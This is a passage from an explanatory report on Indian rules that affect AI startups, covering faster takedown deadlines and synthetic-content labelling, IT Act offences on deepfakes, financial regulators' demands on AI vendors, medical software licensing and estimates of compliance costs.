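| Remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Remove nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images after a complaint by or for the person shown | 24 hours | 2 hours |
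| Decide most complaints asking for removal of other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve other complaints | 15 days | 7 days |
| Remind users of the rules and the consequences of breaking them | Once a year | Every 3 months |

The three-hour limit starts only when the company receives a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised government officer, according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*. The two-hour limit is harder for a small team to meet because a private complaint can start it, and nobody outside the company has checked whether the complaint is true.

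These limits apply to all unlawful content, though news reports often present them as rules for deepfakes. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Client Alert Summary on SGI Amendments* (2026) notes that they also apply to every intermediary, whether or not it offers AI features. A startup that runs a discussion forum with no AI therefore has the same three-hour limit as YouTube.

Section 69A of the IT Act separately lets the government order content blocked on specified grounds, including national security and public order. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) contrasts those orders with notices under section 79, which can concern any unlawful content. Several authorities can send section 79 notices. The Home Ministry's cybercrime centre set up an online portal, Sahyog, for these notices, and in May 2026 the Ministry of Information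 and Broadcasting published its own *Notification* (2026) on issuing them.

### What changed from the October 2025 draft

The final rules are easier for startups to follow than the draft amendment MeitY published for comment in October 2025. The draft's definition was wide enough to include text, and it lacked the exclusions for good-faith work. The draft also required a label to cover at least 10% of an image's area. The final rules require only that the label be prominent, which leaves its size and design to the company.

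Other changes made the rules stricter. The draft placed the labelling duties only on intermediaries that help users create or alter synthetic content. The final version also covers those that help users publish, transmit or share it, which could include messaging apps, listing sites and cloud storage, according to Nishith Desai Associates. A startup that only stores customers' videos may therefore have to think about labels. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas notes that the shorter takedown deadlines were not in the draft, so companies had no chance to comment on them and only ten days to prepare.

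### The proposed continuous label

On 21 April 2026 MeitY proposed adding a stricter labelling rule to the draft amendments it had published in March. The current rule requires a label with "prominent visibility in the visual display" but does not specify how long the label must stay on screen. The new wording would require "continuous and clearly visible display of such label throughout the duration of the content". According to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026), a notice shown only in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough.

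A startup can easily add the label, since software can stamp a small mark on every frame, but the commercial effect could be larger. A shopkeeper may not want "AI-generated" beside his product throughout a 30-second advert. A film studio that uses AI for one background shot would want to know whether the label must stay up for that shot or for the entire film. The proposed wording, "the content", could mean either.

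AZB & Partners record that the ministry accepted comments until 7 May. In August an official said the ministry might separately notify the rule that would make its advisories compulsory, another part of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The ministry does not appear to have notified the continuous label by 6 December 2026, so the February wording still applies.

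### Do the IT Act's offences ban deepfakes?

Sections 66C and 66D of the IT Act do not mention deepfakes or any other technology for making images, although summaries of Indian law often state that they prohibit deepfakes. Both sections date from an amendment passed in 2008, long before people could make convincing fakes on a phone.

**Section 66C**, on identity theft, punishes anyone who "fraudulently or dishonestly" uses another person's electronic signature, password or "any other unique identification feature". A criminal who clones a customer's voice to get past a bank's voice check clearly commits this offence. A face or voice is less clearly an identification feature when nobody is using it to log in. Courts often interpret general words at the end of a list in light of the specific items before them, and signatures and passwords are both means of proving identity. Even if a court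 reads the phrase widely, the prosecution must prove fraud or dishonesty.

**Section 66D** punishes anyone who uses a computer or communication device to cheat by personation. Under Indian criminal law, cheating means deceiving someone and thereby inducing them to hand over property, or to do something that harms them or is likely to. A fake video call in which a "finance director" orders an employee to transfer money is a straightforward case. A faked clip of a candidate insulting voters is much harder to bring under the section, because whoever posts it is usually not pretending to be the candidate to get something from a particular victim. Other laws, such as those on defamation and elections, may still apply to the clip.

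Sections 67 to 67B deal with sexual material, and they too apply regardless of how someone made it.

| Section | What it punishes | Maximum for a first conviction | Does it cover making a fake without sharing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66C | Dishonest use of another person's identification feature | 3 years and ₹1 lakh | Only if the making involves such use |
| 66D | Cheating by personation using a computer | 3 years and ₹1 lakh | No |
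| 67 | Publishing or transmitting obscene material | 3 years and ₹5 lakh | No |
| 67A | Publishing or transmitting sexually explicit material | 5 years and ₹10 lakh | No |
| 67B | Sexual material depicting children, including creating, collecting or downloading it | 5 years and ₹10 lakh | Yes |

A person who posts a sexual deepfake of a colleague can be guilty under section 67A, whether or not the footage is real. Sections 67 and 67A do not apply if the person makes the deepfake but keeps it on their own laptop, because they have not published or transmitted it. Neither offence requires a lack of consent. Because these sections protect public decency, they may not cover a humiliating fake that is not obscene, but they can cover explicit material made by consenting adults.

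Section 67B covers anyone who "creates text or digital images" depicting children in an obscene or sexually explicit manner, or who seeks out or downloads such material. The word "depicting" arguably includes children who do not exist. Because the section covers text, it matters for chatbots, which the labelling rules do not cover.

When an online image generator sends a user an explicit picture he asked for, the company running it has arguably transmitted the picture, even if the user never shows it to anyone. If the company has no safe harbour for its model's output, a prosecutor could try to charge it under section 67A. The filters that the February amendment requires would then be useful evidence that the company had tried to prevent the offence.

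No section of the IT Act makes creating a deepfake of an adult a crime in itself. The law punishes particular uses, such as fraud, and the IT Rules require intermediaries to block or label much of the rest.

### Censorship and the burden on small firms

Critics' main fear about the takedown limits is that companies will remove lawful speech. A company that keeps unlawful content online past the deadline risks its safe harbour. If it removes lawful content in order to comply with the rules, the amendment expressly preserves that protection. With three hours to decide, a company without a lawyer on call has every reason to delete first. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, expects platforms to rely more on automated systems, which could take down parody, satire and political commentary. (Singh describes the new limits as proposals, although they had been in force for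 almost six months.)

Government officials told Singh's newspaper, The Pioneer, that the old 36-hour limit was too slow once harmful content had gone viral. Prasada defended the amendment in the Lok Sabha on 6 August as a response to the threat of deepfakes, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The speed at which content spreads is a good argument for the two-hour limit on intimate images, where the harm to the victim grows with every copy. It is a weaker argument for the three-hour limit, which also covers defamation and other content whose legality can take a court months to decide.

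On censorship, the government points to safeguards in force since 15 November 2025. Digital India, its digital policy programme, says they make removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable". Officials must now give reasons in their takedown notices. *Tell users about takedown notices* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 MeitY also advised platforms to show these notices to affected users. Users could then challenge a removal, though usually after the content has gone. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under section 69A.

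The draft amendments from March 2026 have drawn stronger criticism. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) called on the government to withdraw them because they would treat ordinary users who comment on news like registered publishers. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that the clause on compulsory advisories would give MeitY "uncanalised power", meaning power without legal limits to guide it, as ThePrint reported. The draft requires each direction to be consistent with the Act and the rules, but a company that doubted whether a direction met this requirement would have to risk its safe harbour to find out.

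Singh expects small firms to struggle with the cost of moderation, detection tools and permanent identifiers. The government has partly addressed this by dropping the 10% label and requiring only large platforms to check users' declarations. But the takedown deadlines have no exemption for small companies, so a startup that hosts users' content needs someone who can respond at night and on public holidays. MeitY could add a size threshold by amending the IT Rules, and the AIGEG could recommend one.

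## Selling AI to banks, brokers, insurers and hospitals

The data and content rules apply to startups directly, but financial regulators mostly affect startups through their customers. The RBI licenses banks, SEBI registers brokers and fund managers, and the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India (IRDAI) registers insurers. A company that only sells software to these firms usually needs no licence from any of the three regulators.

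Suppose a startup in Pune has built a model that predicts whether a small shopkeeper will repay a debt. A bank wants to use it to decide on loans, and an insurer that covers wholesalers against unpaid bills wants to use it to set premiums. The bank's and insurer's regulators don't supervise the startup, but their rules will affect how it builds and runs the model.

### How the duty reaches the vendor

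The RBI holds the bank responsible for a model's results, whoever built the model. RBI deputy governor Swaminathan J says in Business Standard's *Making outsourcing work* (2026) that banks may outsource activities, but not "responsibility or accountability for outcomes". A contract can settle whether the bank or the startup bears a loss, but it cannot release the bank from its duties to customers and the RBI. If the model wrongly rejects thousands of shopkeepers, the RBI will question the bank, and the bank will check its contract with the startup to see who bears the loss.

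IMA India, a business research group that interviewed senior executives at its member companies, lists the terms these contracts now have to address, including audit rights, notice of changes to the model, logs, security tests and limits on the use of data. An indemnity makes the startup reimburse the bank for specified losses. Exit rights let the bank end the arrangement and recover its data, and often require the startup to keep the service running for a period.

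IMA India found that such terms matter most in banking and insurance, where regulators have explicit outsourcing rules. In other sectors, their quality varies widely. A startup may be able to negotiate a cap on its indemnity, but it has little chance of removing a term that the regulator requires the bank to include.

### Banks and other lenders

The RBI's 2023 directions on outsourcing IT services, which it moved into consolidated directions in November 2025, bind banks and the larger non-bank lenders. A bank's contract with an IT vendor must let the bank, its auditors and the RBI inspect the vendor, and the bank must approve subcontractors. The bank must also report a cyber incident to the RBI within six hours of the vendor detecting it, so it will want the startup to call within an hour or two. It is unclear whether the reporting deadline under the data protection rules also starts when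 a supplier learns of a breach.

These directions cover outsourcing that could seriously affect the bank or its customers, and exclude ordinary purchases of licensed software. A startup that installs its model on the bank's servers may therefore avoid some of the terms, but one that processes borrowers' data on its own servers probably won't.

The RBI's 2025 directions on digital lending add duties for loans that customers obtain largely through apps and websites. A company that acts as a lender's agent in finding customers, supporting credit decisions or recovering loans is a "lending service provider", and the lender must vet it and answer for its conduct. Borrowers' data must be stored on servers in India. If a company processes the data abroad, it must delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within 24 hours. These directions would therefore stop the Pune startup from sending a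 shopkeeper's bank statements to an American model provider that keeps them for a month, even though the DPDP Act would allow it.

In August 2025 a committee appointed by the RBI published the FREE-AI (Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence) report. It is the RBI's best-known document on AI, but it creates no duties. AZB & Partners count 26 recommendations in six areas: infrastructure, policy, capacity, governance, protection and assurance. The committee also suggested that supervisors be lenient about a first error if the firm had sensible safeguards. That would make it easier for a bank to try a new vendor, but a bank could not rely on this leniency until the RBI adopted the idea.

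#### The model-risk guidance of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the RBI issued guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI and systems bought from vendors, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). It covers nearly every kind of bank, non-bank lenders of all sizes and credit bureaus. These firms remain accountable for the models they use and should independently validate any they buy, even if the vendor supplies a certificate.

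The June draft of the RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) gives the detail. Its definition of a model is wide enough to include a spreadsheet, if a bank uses the spreadsheet to set loan rates, so a vendor gains nothing by calling its product "analytics" instead of AI. For a third-party model, the draft asks the bank to:

- check the vendor's credibility, the model's method and limitations, and the quality of its data before buying
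- obtain enough technical documentation to validate the model
- secure audit rights for itself and its supervisor, and terms on continuity and exit
- repeat the validation and approval after any material change
- restrict its use of an AI model if the vendor discloses too little about it

The documentation could be the hardest part for the Pune startup, because its method may be its only valuable asset. The startup can ask for confidentiality, but a bank that cannot see how the model reaches a score may use it only for minor decisions. If the startup built its product on another company's large model, it may not have that information itself.

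The draft also puts every third-party model, however low its risk, under closer oversight by the risk committee of the bank's board. A low-risk model that the bank builds itself could go through a lower level of approval. This gives banks a reason to build simple tools in-house or buy from a few large vendors whose products their committees already know.

Both versions of the guidance read as advice. The draft tells banks what they "should" do, and the RBI's binding directions override it wherever the two conflict. An earlier RBI draft, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* (2024), was much firmer. It cited the RBI's statutory powers, stated that lenders "shall" adopt the principles, and gave them six months to validate their existing credit models. The change gives small banks more room to adapt the principles to their size, but most banks will probably follow them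 closely because the RBI inspects them. EconoTimes reports that the RBI may add further AI-specific requirements, with no timetable.

In July 2026 the RBI also proposed that banks and other lenders put a board committee in charge of data and keep one authoritative version of each data item, as ANI reported in *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026). The draft covers data that lenders share with third parties, so it could add more clauses to the startup's contracts.

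### Brokers, exchanges and fund managers

SEBI has put the principle of accountability into binding regulations. Since February 2025, anyone it regulates who uses AI has been "solely responsible" for the privacy and security of investors' data, the tool's output, and compliance with the law, according to Lexplosion's *SEBI issues guidelines on AI usage*. This applies whether they designed the tool or bought it, and however little they use it.

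If a startup sells a broker a stock-picking tool that recommends unsuitable shares, investors can claim against the broker, which may then seek compensation from the startup under its indemnity. A startup that advises investors itself has to register with SEBI, and the regulations then apply to it directly.

SEBI has also required brokers and other market firms to report their AI systems since 2019, according to its board paper proposing the 2025 amendments. A firm with no such system must file a report saying so. Chartered Secretary (2026) describes an April 2026 circular from the National Stock Exchange that sets a deadline for these reports and penalties for missing it. Customers are therefore likely to ask a vendor what its product does and whether it counts as AI.

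In June 2025 SEBI proposed a more detailed framework in its consultation paper, *Guidelines for Responsible Usage of AI/ML in Indian Securities Markets*. Firms would have to test their models away from live trading, check them for bias, tell clients about their risks and limitations, and have skilled staff oversee them. Rediff's *Sebi Proposes AI/ML Guidelines for Securities Markets* reports that SEBI also suggested a "regulatory lite" regime for uses that do not directly affect customers. A startup selling a tool that sorts a broker's internal documents would benefit from this lighter regime.

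SEBI has not yet turned these proposals into final guidelines. Its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, promised guidelines on AI trading "soon" in May 2026. In August he described a framework with mandatory human oversight, data controls and kill switches, according to News Arena's *SEBI to soon issue AI/ML guidelines for capital markets* (2026). Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026) reported in mid-November that the guidelines were still coming soon, and Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) described SEBI as still preparing them on 21 November. A startup designing a product for brokers must guess at the final terms for now, though it can safely include a way for a person to override or stop the model.

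SEBI's May 2026 advisory on AI tools that find software vulnerabilities may affect vendors sooner. AZB & Partners report that it recommends requiring strong authentication for connections between systems and allowing only connections on an approved list. A startup whose product connects to a broker's systems would have to get that connection onto the list.

### Insurers

IRDAI has published less about AI. IMA India calls the technology requirements in IRDAI's 2026 cybersecurity guidelines "relatively modest" and found no specific benchmarks for testing an insurance model's fairness or validity. Broader insurance rules still matter to vendors. Insurers must keep policy and claims records in Indian data centres. IRDAI's 2017 outsourcing regulations, since replaced, also reserved underwriting and claims decisions for the insurer, much as the RBI reserves loan approvals for the bank. The Pune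 startup should therefore present its score as advice to the insurer's staff and let them make the decision.

The main RBI and SEBI documents differ widely in their legal force:

| Document | Date | Effect on the regulated firm |
|---|---|---|
| RBI directions on IT outsourcing | 2023 | Binding |
| RBI directions on digital lending | 2025 | Binding |
| SEBI amendments on responsibility for AI | February 2025 | Binding |
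| SEBI consultation paper on AI | June 2025 | Proposal |
| FREE-AI report | August 2025 | Advice from a committee |
| SEBI advisory on vulnerability-finding AI | May 2026 | Advice |
| RBI data governance framework | July 2026 | Draft |
| RBI guidance on model risk | December 2026 | Guidance that supervisors are likely to expect firms to follow |

Once a firm copies any of these recommendations into a contract, the vendor has to comply with it. A bank can change "should" to "shall", and a startup that failed to comply would then be in breach of contract, even though no law required compliance.

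### One credit model, two customers

The bank and the insurer need mostly the same things from the Pune startup. Both want to know how the model works, where the data is stored and who can see it. Storing the data on servers in India would satisfy both. The startup's file for the bank's validation, which includes tests for accuracy and bias, would probably cover more than the insurer asks for. The startup could also use one process to report incidents to both customers, although each customer would then report to its own regulator.

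The differences begin when the startup updates the model. If it retrains every month, the bank may have to treat each new version as a material change and validate it again, while the insurer may accept it immediately. The startup would then have to maintain an old version for the bank and a new one for the insurer. It would also need to keep the two customers' data apart, so that an RBI inspector examining the bank's records doesn't see the insurer's.

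Training causes a sharper conflict, because the startup would like to train its model on the bank's repayment records and sell the improved model to the insurer. The bank's contract may forbid that. Under the DPDP Act, the startup would also need its own legal basis, since it would be using the data for its own purpose. A shopkeeper who agreed to a credit check for a loan did not agree to help price an insurance policy. The startup can ask both customers for permission, but the bank has little reason to improve a product for other firms.

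The RBI's guidance may also conflict with the DPDP Act. The June draft asks banks to document AI models well enough for "traceability, reproducibility, and auditability", and to keep the documentation for at least ten years after retiring a model. Exactly reproducing a trained model usually requires its training data. But when the Act requires a company to erase data, the company can keep it only if another law requires it to, and guidance that uses "should" may not count as such a law. The safest course is probably to keep the code, the test results and a description of the datasets, and to delete individual records when the Act requires it.

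Testing for bias raises a similar question. To check whether the model treats women or a religious minority unfairly, the startup needs to know which shopkeepers belong to those groups. It doesn't need that information to calculate a score, so it would have to justify collecting it for a separate purpose. The RBI draft calls for fairness assessments but doesn't explain how to obtain the data for them.

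### Medical software

A health startup may need a licence of its own. Since April 2020, India's definition of a medical device has included software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Classification depends on that intended purpose, not on whether the software uses AI or runs on a hospital machine. For example, the definition covers a program that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, but not one that books X-ray appointments.

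Many products fall between these examples. A chatbot that gives general advice on diet is probably outside the definition of a medical device, but the same chatbot could fall within it if the startup advertises it as a way to detect diabetes. The startup's website and sales material are evidence of the product's purpose.

The Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO) regulates AI-enabled medical devices, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The Medical Devices Rules, 2017 group devices into four risk classes, from A (lowest) to D (highest). State authorities license Indian manufacturers of class A and B devices, while CDSCO licenses those of class C and D devices and all imports. The simplest class A devices need only registration. The startup must run a quality management system, and it may need clinical evidence if no similar device is on the market.

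A change that affects a device's performance can require fresh approval, a rule that suits devices that rarely change better than AI models that are retrained every few weeks. CDSCO published draft guidance on medical software in 2025, which IMA India says creates a pathway for AI-enabled devices. No equivalent exists for AI used in applications to approve new drugs. One large drug company told IMA India that it uses AI to organise and analyse data for those applications but leaves clinical conclusions to people. Startups will find it easier to sell such companies document tools than tools that make medical judgements.

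The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), a government body, published ethical guidelines on AI in 2023. Under these guidelines, developers should test their systems on the populations that will use them, protect patients' data, check for bias and keep a clinician in control. Patients should know when a doctor is using AI and be free to refuse it. An ethics committee should review research that involves patients or their data.

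A startup that wants to test its X-ray reader in a hospital needs approval from the hospital's ethics committee, which is likely to apply the ICMR guidelines even though they are not law. Like a bank, a hospital also passes on its duties by contract. The startup therefore answers to the device regulator for the product's safety and to the hospital for its handling of patients' data.

### Self-audits for competition risks

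The Competition Commission of India, which enforces competition law in every sector, has issued a guidance note that encourages companies to audit their own AI systems. AZB & Partners list it as an advisory dated March 2026. The commission wants companies to look for ways their systems could harm competition, and to be open about the role of AI in pricing, ranking and deciding who is eligible for a service.

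Most startups can treat the voluntary self-audit as a sensible annual check, but it matters more to a company that sells the same pricing tool to several competitors. If the tool uses one hotel's confidential data to recommend prices to the hotel next door, the two may end up coordinating their prices without ever speaking. The law against price-fixing applies whether or not the company does the audit.

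### Is fragmentation the main problem?

Fragmented regulation makes things somewhat harder for startups, but the evidence doesn't show that it is their main problem. PracticeMock's health startup is an illustration, and Bhat's "maze" is one commentator's opinion. Neither measures how much time or money a company loses to conflicting rules.

The Pune startup would face few rules that directly contradict each other. The RBI and SEBI both hold the customer responsible for a vendor's model, and SEBI's planned human oversight and kill switches closely resemble controls in the RBI's draft. The startup's bigger problem would be having to prove much the same thing in several formats and on different dates. This burden grows with every sector a startup enters, so a company that sells only to banks largely avoids it.

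Even that company would face varied demands, because the RBI leaves much of the detail to each bank. Under the June draft, each bank sets its own risk tiers and decides what counts as a material change and how explainable a model must be. A startup that sells to five banks could therefore have to meet five different standards, even though the RBI regulates all five.

Uncertainty appears to be a separate problem. Several firms that IMA India interviewed had held back AI projects because they could not estimate their legal exposure, although no rule prohibited the projects. They knew that a regulator would hold them responsible for a failure, but not what level of control it would later consider sufficient. These were established companies, the kind of customers that startups need, so a postponed project can mean a lost sale for a startup. The interviews don't show how common the problem is.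 A single rulebook would not help much if it were equally vague about the level of control required.

A single rulebook could also make things worse for some startups. IMA India notes that a company can now launch an AI assistant for a sales team without registering it or publishing technical documents. Rules covering every sector might hold such products to a bank's standards. Chambers reports few AI-specific enforcement actions so far, so most of the pressure on vendors now comes from cautious customers.

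The AIGEG could help by getting regulators to accept one format for documenting a model, with extra pages for each sector. This may take time because the sector regulators are not members of the group. A common certificate, one of the rewards that the AI Governance Guidelines suggest, would be less useful to a startup selling to banks, because the RBI now expects a bank to do its own validation of the model even if the vendor has a certificate. Only the RBI can change that requirement.

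## What compliance costs a small company

Nobody seems to have properly measured what data and AI rules cost an Indian startup. The published figures are mostly estimates by law firms, investors and founders, or come from surveys of other kinds of company. Most concern the DPDP Act, and the rupee estimates for a small company range from ₹20 lakh (2 million rupees) a year to a one-time ₹1.5 crore (15 million).

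### Estimates for small firms

The highest estimate is from the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, which expects smaller companies to spend ₹1–1.5 crore before May 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Companies To Incur up to Rs 18 Cr One-Time Cost*. After that, companies would spend between ₹50 lakh and ₹10 crore a year, depending on their size. The article gives no sample or method and does not define "smaller".

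The figure is probably too high for a 20-person company. It includes the cost of hiring a data protection officer, which the Act requires only of significant data fiduciaries. It also seems to be based on companies handling thousands of requests a year from people who want to see their data. A startup that sells software to a few dozen businesses would receive very few.

Deepak Sharma, co-founder of the startup investor India Accelerator, gave NDTV a lower estimate. He said a startup that spends ₹1–2 crore a year could have to spend another ₹20–40 lakh on consent systems, security, audits and tracking where its data came from. NDTV calls this a rise of 10–20%, but ₹20 lakh on top of ₹1 crore and ₹40 lakh on top of ₹2 crore are both 20%. Sharma presumably sees many startups' budgets, but the article cites no data from them.

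He also expects delays. Legal reviews and security checks could stretch a product launch from weeks to months, which would hold up revenue and fundraising. For a company with a year's cash left, a three-month delay could matter more than the legal fees, and none of the rupee estimates appears to include the cost of delays.

Kapil Bhatia, founder of the fashion brand UNIREC, told Apparel Resources that he expected to spend ₹50–75 lakh on compliance, including cloud security and checks by outside firms. UNIREC had raised ₹1.5 crore from an investor the year before, so compliance would use up a third to a half of that money. This is a forecast from a single company, which does not sell AI.

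At the other extreme, the security company CodeSecure warns very young startups against buying compliance software designed for large enterprises, which it says costs ₹5–15 lakh a year. It says a startup with fewer than 10,000 users can comply with a spreadsheet listing its data, a privacy notice on its website and an email address for requests. This understates the requirements, because the Act also requires companies of every size to have security safeguards and report breaches. Still, much of the cost depends on what a founder chooses to buy.

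### Surveys, fees and official figures

The best-known survey figure for small businesses' compliance costs is ₹13–17 lakh a year, from a June 2025 report by TeamLease RegTech, which sells compliance software. The Tribune's *Regulatory compliance costs weigh heavily on small businesses* explains that the figure describes a manufacturer with one factory in one state and more than 1,450 obligations a year under seven categories of law. A software startup has no factory to license, so the figure is a poor guide to its costs. Oddly, Sharma's estimate for data protection alone is higher than TeamLease's for all of a small manufacturer's compliance.

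The 2025 survey on responsible AI by Nasscom, the software industry's trade body, covered 574 senior executives, including some from startups. Analytics India Magazine reports that 43% of respondents named a lack of good data as a barrier and 20% named regulatory uncertainty. Startups and large companies were particularly concerned about ambiguous rules, while small and medium-sized firms ranked the cost of implementation second among their challenges. That cost covers responsible AI practices in general, including many that no law requires.

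In the same survey, 16% of startups had mature practices for responsible AI, compared with 46% of large companies, according to The Tribune. Cost may explain part of the gap, but a year-old company has also had less time to write policies.

Other surveys cover mainly established companies and measure readiness rather than cost, so a founder can't use them to set a compliance budget. Jha (2026) reports in *India's Enterprise AI Investment Jumps 119%, Governance Measures Lag Behind* that ServiceNow, a business software company, found that 22% of Indian enterprises had procedures for testing, auditing and assessing the risks of AI. EY's survey of more than 150 professionals, *India’s data privacy shift*, found stronger compliance in finance and technology than in some other sectors.

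Consulting firms expect Indian companies to spend nearly ₹20,000 crore in the first year of implementing the DPDP Act, according to a press report reproduced by the law firm JSA. This is the largest estimate in circulation, and consulting firms stand to earn some of that money. The total covers companies of all sizes, so it doesn't show a startup's share.

Good figures for professional fees are equally scarce, and there appears to be no reliable survey of what Indian AI startups pay for legal advice, security audits or tests of their models. ITLN's *83% logistics firms missed at least one critical compliance* reports TeamLease RegTech's finding that compliance consultants cost about ₹1 lakh a month, but the survey covered logistics firms and about a third of the cost was for labour law.

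There also seems to be no official or academic estimate of what the DPDP Act costs a startup. The government has said the burden will be lighter for small companies. A January 2025 Press Information Bureau note on the draft rules described "graded responsibilities" for startups and small businesses. In December 2025, Prasada told the Lok Sabha that the Act and rules provide a simplified framework for startups, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Simplified compliance framework for start-ups and certain data fiduciaries under DPDP Act* (2025), which gives no details or costs.

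By contrast, *Same rules different realities MSMEs under the DPDP Act* (2025), from the law firm Economic Laws Practice, calls the Act "size-neutral" because its basic duties don't depend on a company's turnover or number of employees. This description is more accurate until the government uses its power to exempt startups.

### Why fixed costs weigh more on small firms

A fixed cost stays roughly the same however much a company sells. For example, a lawyer charges about the same to write a privacy notice for 1,000 users as for a million.

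Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs every company ₹25 lakh a year. That is 12.5% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of ₹2 crore, but only 0.125% for one with ₹200 crore. The larger company could easily absorb the cost, while the smaller one might have to give up hiring an engineer or two.

Staying on call for incident reports and takedowns is another fixed cost. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each. A large platform already employs such a team, but a 20-person startup can't spare a fifth of its staff, so its engineers will probably take turns being on call overnight.

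Compliance costs rise with company size because large companies have more data and more systems. King Stubb & Kasiva estimates one-time costs of ₹2.5–18 crore for large companies. The top of that range is 18 times its lowest estimate for small companies. If these estimates are roughly right, a company with 100 times a small company's revenue would still spend a much smaller share of its revenue on compliance.

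Large companies may also have done some of the work already. Rediff's *IT Firms Brace For DPDP With Minimal Disruption* (2025) reports that Indian IT service providers expect to learn the new rules quickly because they have followed European privacy rules for years. The International Bar Association's *The practicalities of implementing India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act* cautions that global policies won't cover everything, since India has its own requirements and new institutions such as consent managers. Still, adapting an existing privacy programme should be cheaper than starting one.

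Startups have an advantage because they have few old systems to change. In *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test* (Mohan, 2026), Rishi Agrawal, the head of TeamLease RegTech, says big banks' largest compliance cost will be changing their existing systems to request consent for each purpose and delete data on time. A startup can build these functions into its first version.

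A startup has to decide which compliance systems to build before it knows which exemptions it will get, because the exemption powers and the duties start on the same day. As Economic Laws Practice points out, a startup that prepares on time may pay for systems that an exemption then makes unnecessary. The government could remove much of this risk without changing the law by announcing its exemption plans early.

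### Two invented companies

The costs also depend heavily on what a company sells. For example, one hypothetical 20-person startup sells lenders an assistant that explains loans to borrowers in a lifelike synthetic voice, inside the lender's app. Another, of the same size, sells businesses a tool that writes and checks code.

The table lists their main duties under the rules on data, content and finance, as of 6 December 2026. It leaves out tax, labour and company law. In the last column, "Coordination" means an inter-ministerial body could lighten the work by getting officials to share forms or publish guidance, without amending any binding text. "Change in law" means lightening the work would require amending an Act, a rule or a regulator's binding direction.

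| Duty | Where it comes from | In force now? | Loan assistant | Coding tool | What could lighten it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report cyber incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days | Regulator: CERT-In directions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Coordination: one incident form for all authorities |
| Protect sensitive data such as passwords and bank details | Rule: 2011 rules under the IT Act | Yes, until May 2027 | Yes | Yes, mainly passwords | Change in law, already scheduled |
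| Give notice and obtain consent | Statute and rule: DPDP Act and Rules | From May 2027 | For its own purposes, such as training on calls | For user details it collects for itself | Coordination: official templates |
| Secure personal data and report breaches | Statute and rule: DPDP Act and Rules | From May 2027 | Directly for its own data, by contract for borrowers' data | Same, but usually with less data | Coordination: the same incident form |
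| Keep personal data and processing logs for a year | Rule: DPDP Rules | From May 2027 | Yes, for its own data | Yes, for its own data | Change in law |
| Label realistic synthetic speech and block misuse | Rule: IT Rules | Yes, for intermediaries | Unclear | No, its output is text | Coordination: guidance on who is an intermediary |
| Remove unlawful content within three hours of an order or notice | Rule: IT Rules | Yes, for intermediaries | Possibly, for recordings it stores for lenders | Possibly, for code it stores for customers | Change in law |
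| Allow audits and report incidents to the lender | Customer contract, required by RBI outsourcing directions | Yes | Yes, if the outsourcing is significant | Rarely, and only when it sells to lenders | Change in law |
| Store digital borrowers' data in India | Customer contract, required by RBI lending directions | Yes | Yes | No | Change in law |
| Supply documents for the lender's checks on the model | Customer contract, following RBI guidance | Once the contract includes it | Yes, if it influences lending decisions | Unlikely | Coordination: one format for all lenders |
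| Meet the customer's own security and indemnity terms | Customer contract | Once signed | Yes | Yes | Coordination: voluntary model clauses |

The two companies have the same number of employees, but the loan assistant will cost far more to keep compliant. Its founders have to deal with lenders' auditors, keep borrowers' data in India, and decide whether the labelling rules apply to them. A spoken disclosure at the start of each conversation would be cheap, so they should probably include one either way.

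Lenders are likely to ask for more before May 2027. According to Mohan, banks are revisiting their arrangements with fintech companies, and Bank of Baroda has told its business units to add data protection terms to vendor agreements. The size of the new fines helps explain this. The maximum DPDP fine for one security failure is more than four times the total penalties the RBI imposed in the 2025 financial year, which came to ₹53.78 crore in 353 cases, an average of about ₹15 lakh.

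The startup will still face reviews after it passes a lender's first one. A public-sector bank official told Rediff, in *DPDP to Push Up IT Costs for Banks, Firms* (2025), that audits and assessments of vendors are now "ongoing responsibilities". Economic Laws Practice advises small vendors to resist terms that go beyond the Act, though a startup with one large customer may have little choice.

Deleting borrowers' data will also take work. Mohan notes that the money-laundering law requires banks to keep transaction records for five years, which overrides the DPDP Act's duty to delete them. Someone has to separate the records the bank must keep from ordinary conversations about interest rates, and the bank may well give that job to the startup.

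Compliance is easier at first for the coding tool because it needs little personal data. Its founders could still face compliance problems if a customer connects the tool to a test database full of real people's details, because the startup would then be that customer's data processor. The founders could avoid much of the resulting cost by telling customers to use made-up test data and by having the tool detect and skip personal details.

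Coordination could lighten six of the eleven duties, mainly by reducing paperwork. Economic Laws Practice suggests that MeitY publish template notices and a simple checklist showing when the DPDP Act applies. These would save both startups some legal fees. A shared incident form would save time during a breach, although the six-hour deadline would remain. The common format for model documents would help the loan assistant most, but only if the RBI and individual lenders accepted it.

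Easing the other five duties would require a change in law, but not a new Act of Parliament. MeitY could shorten the one-year retention period or give small companies longer takedown deadlines by amending its own rules. The RBI would have to relax the audit and data storage requirements, which are probably among the loan assistant's largest costs.

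## The AIGEG and its expert committee: members, powers and routes to binding rules

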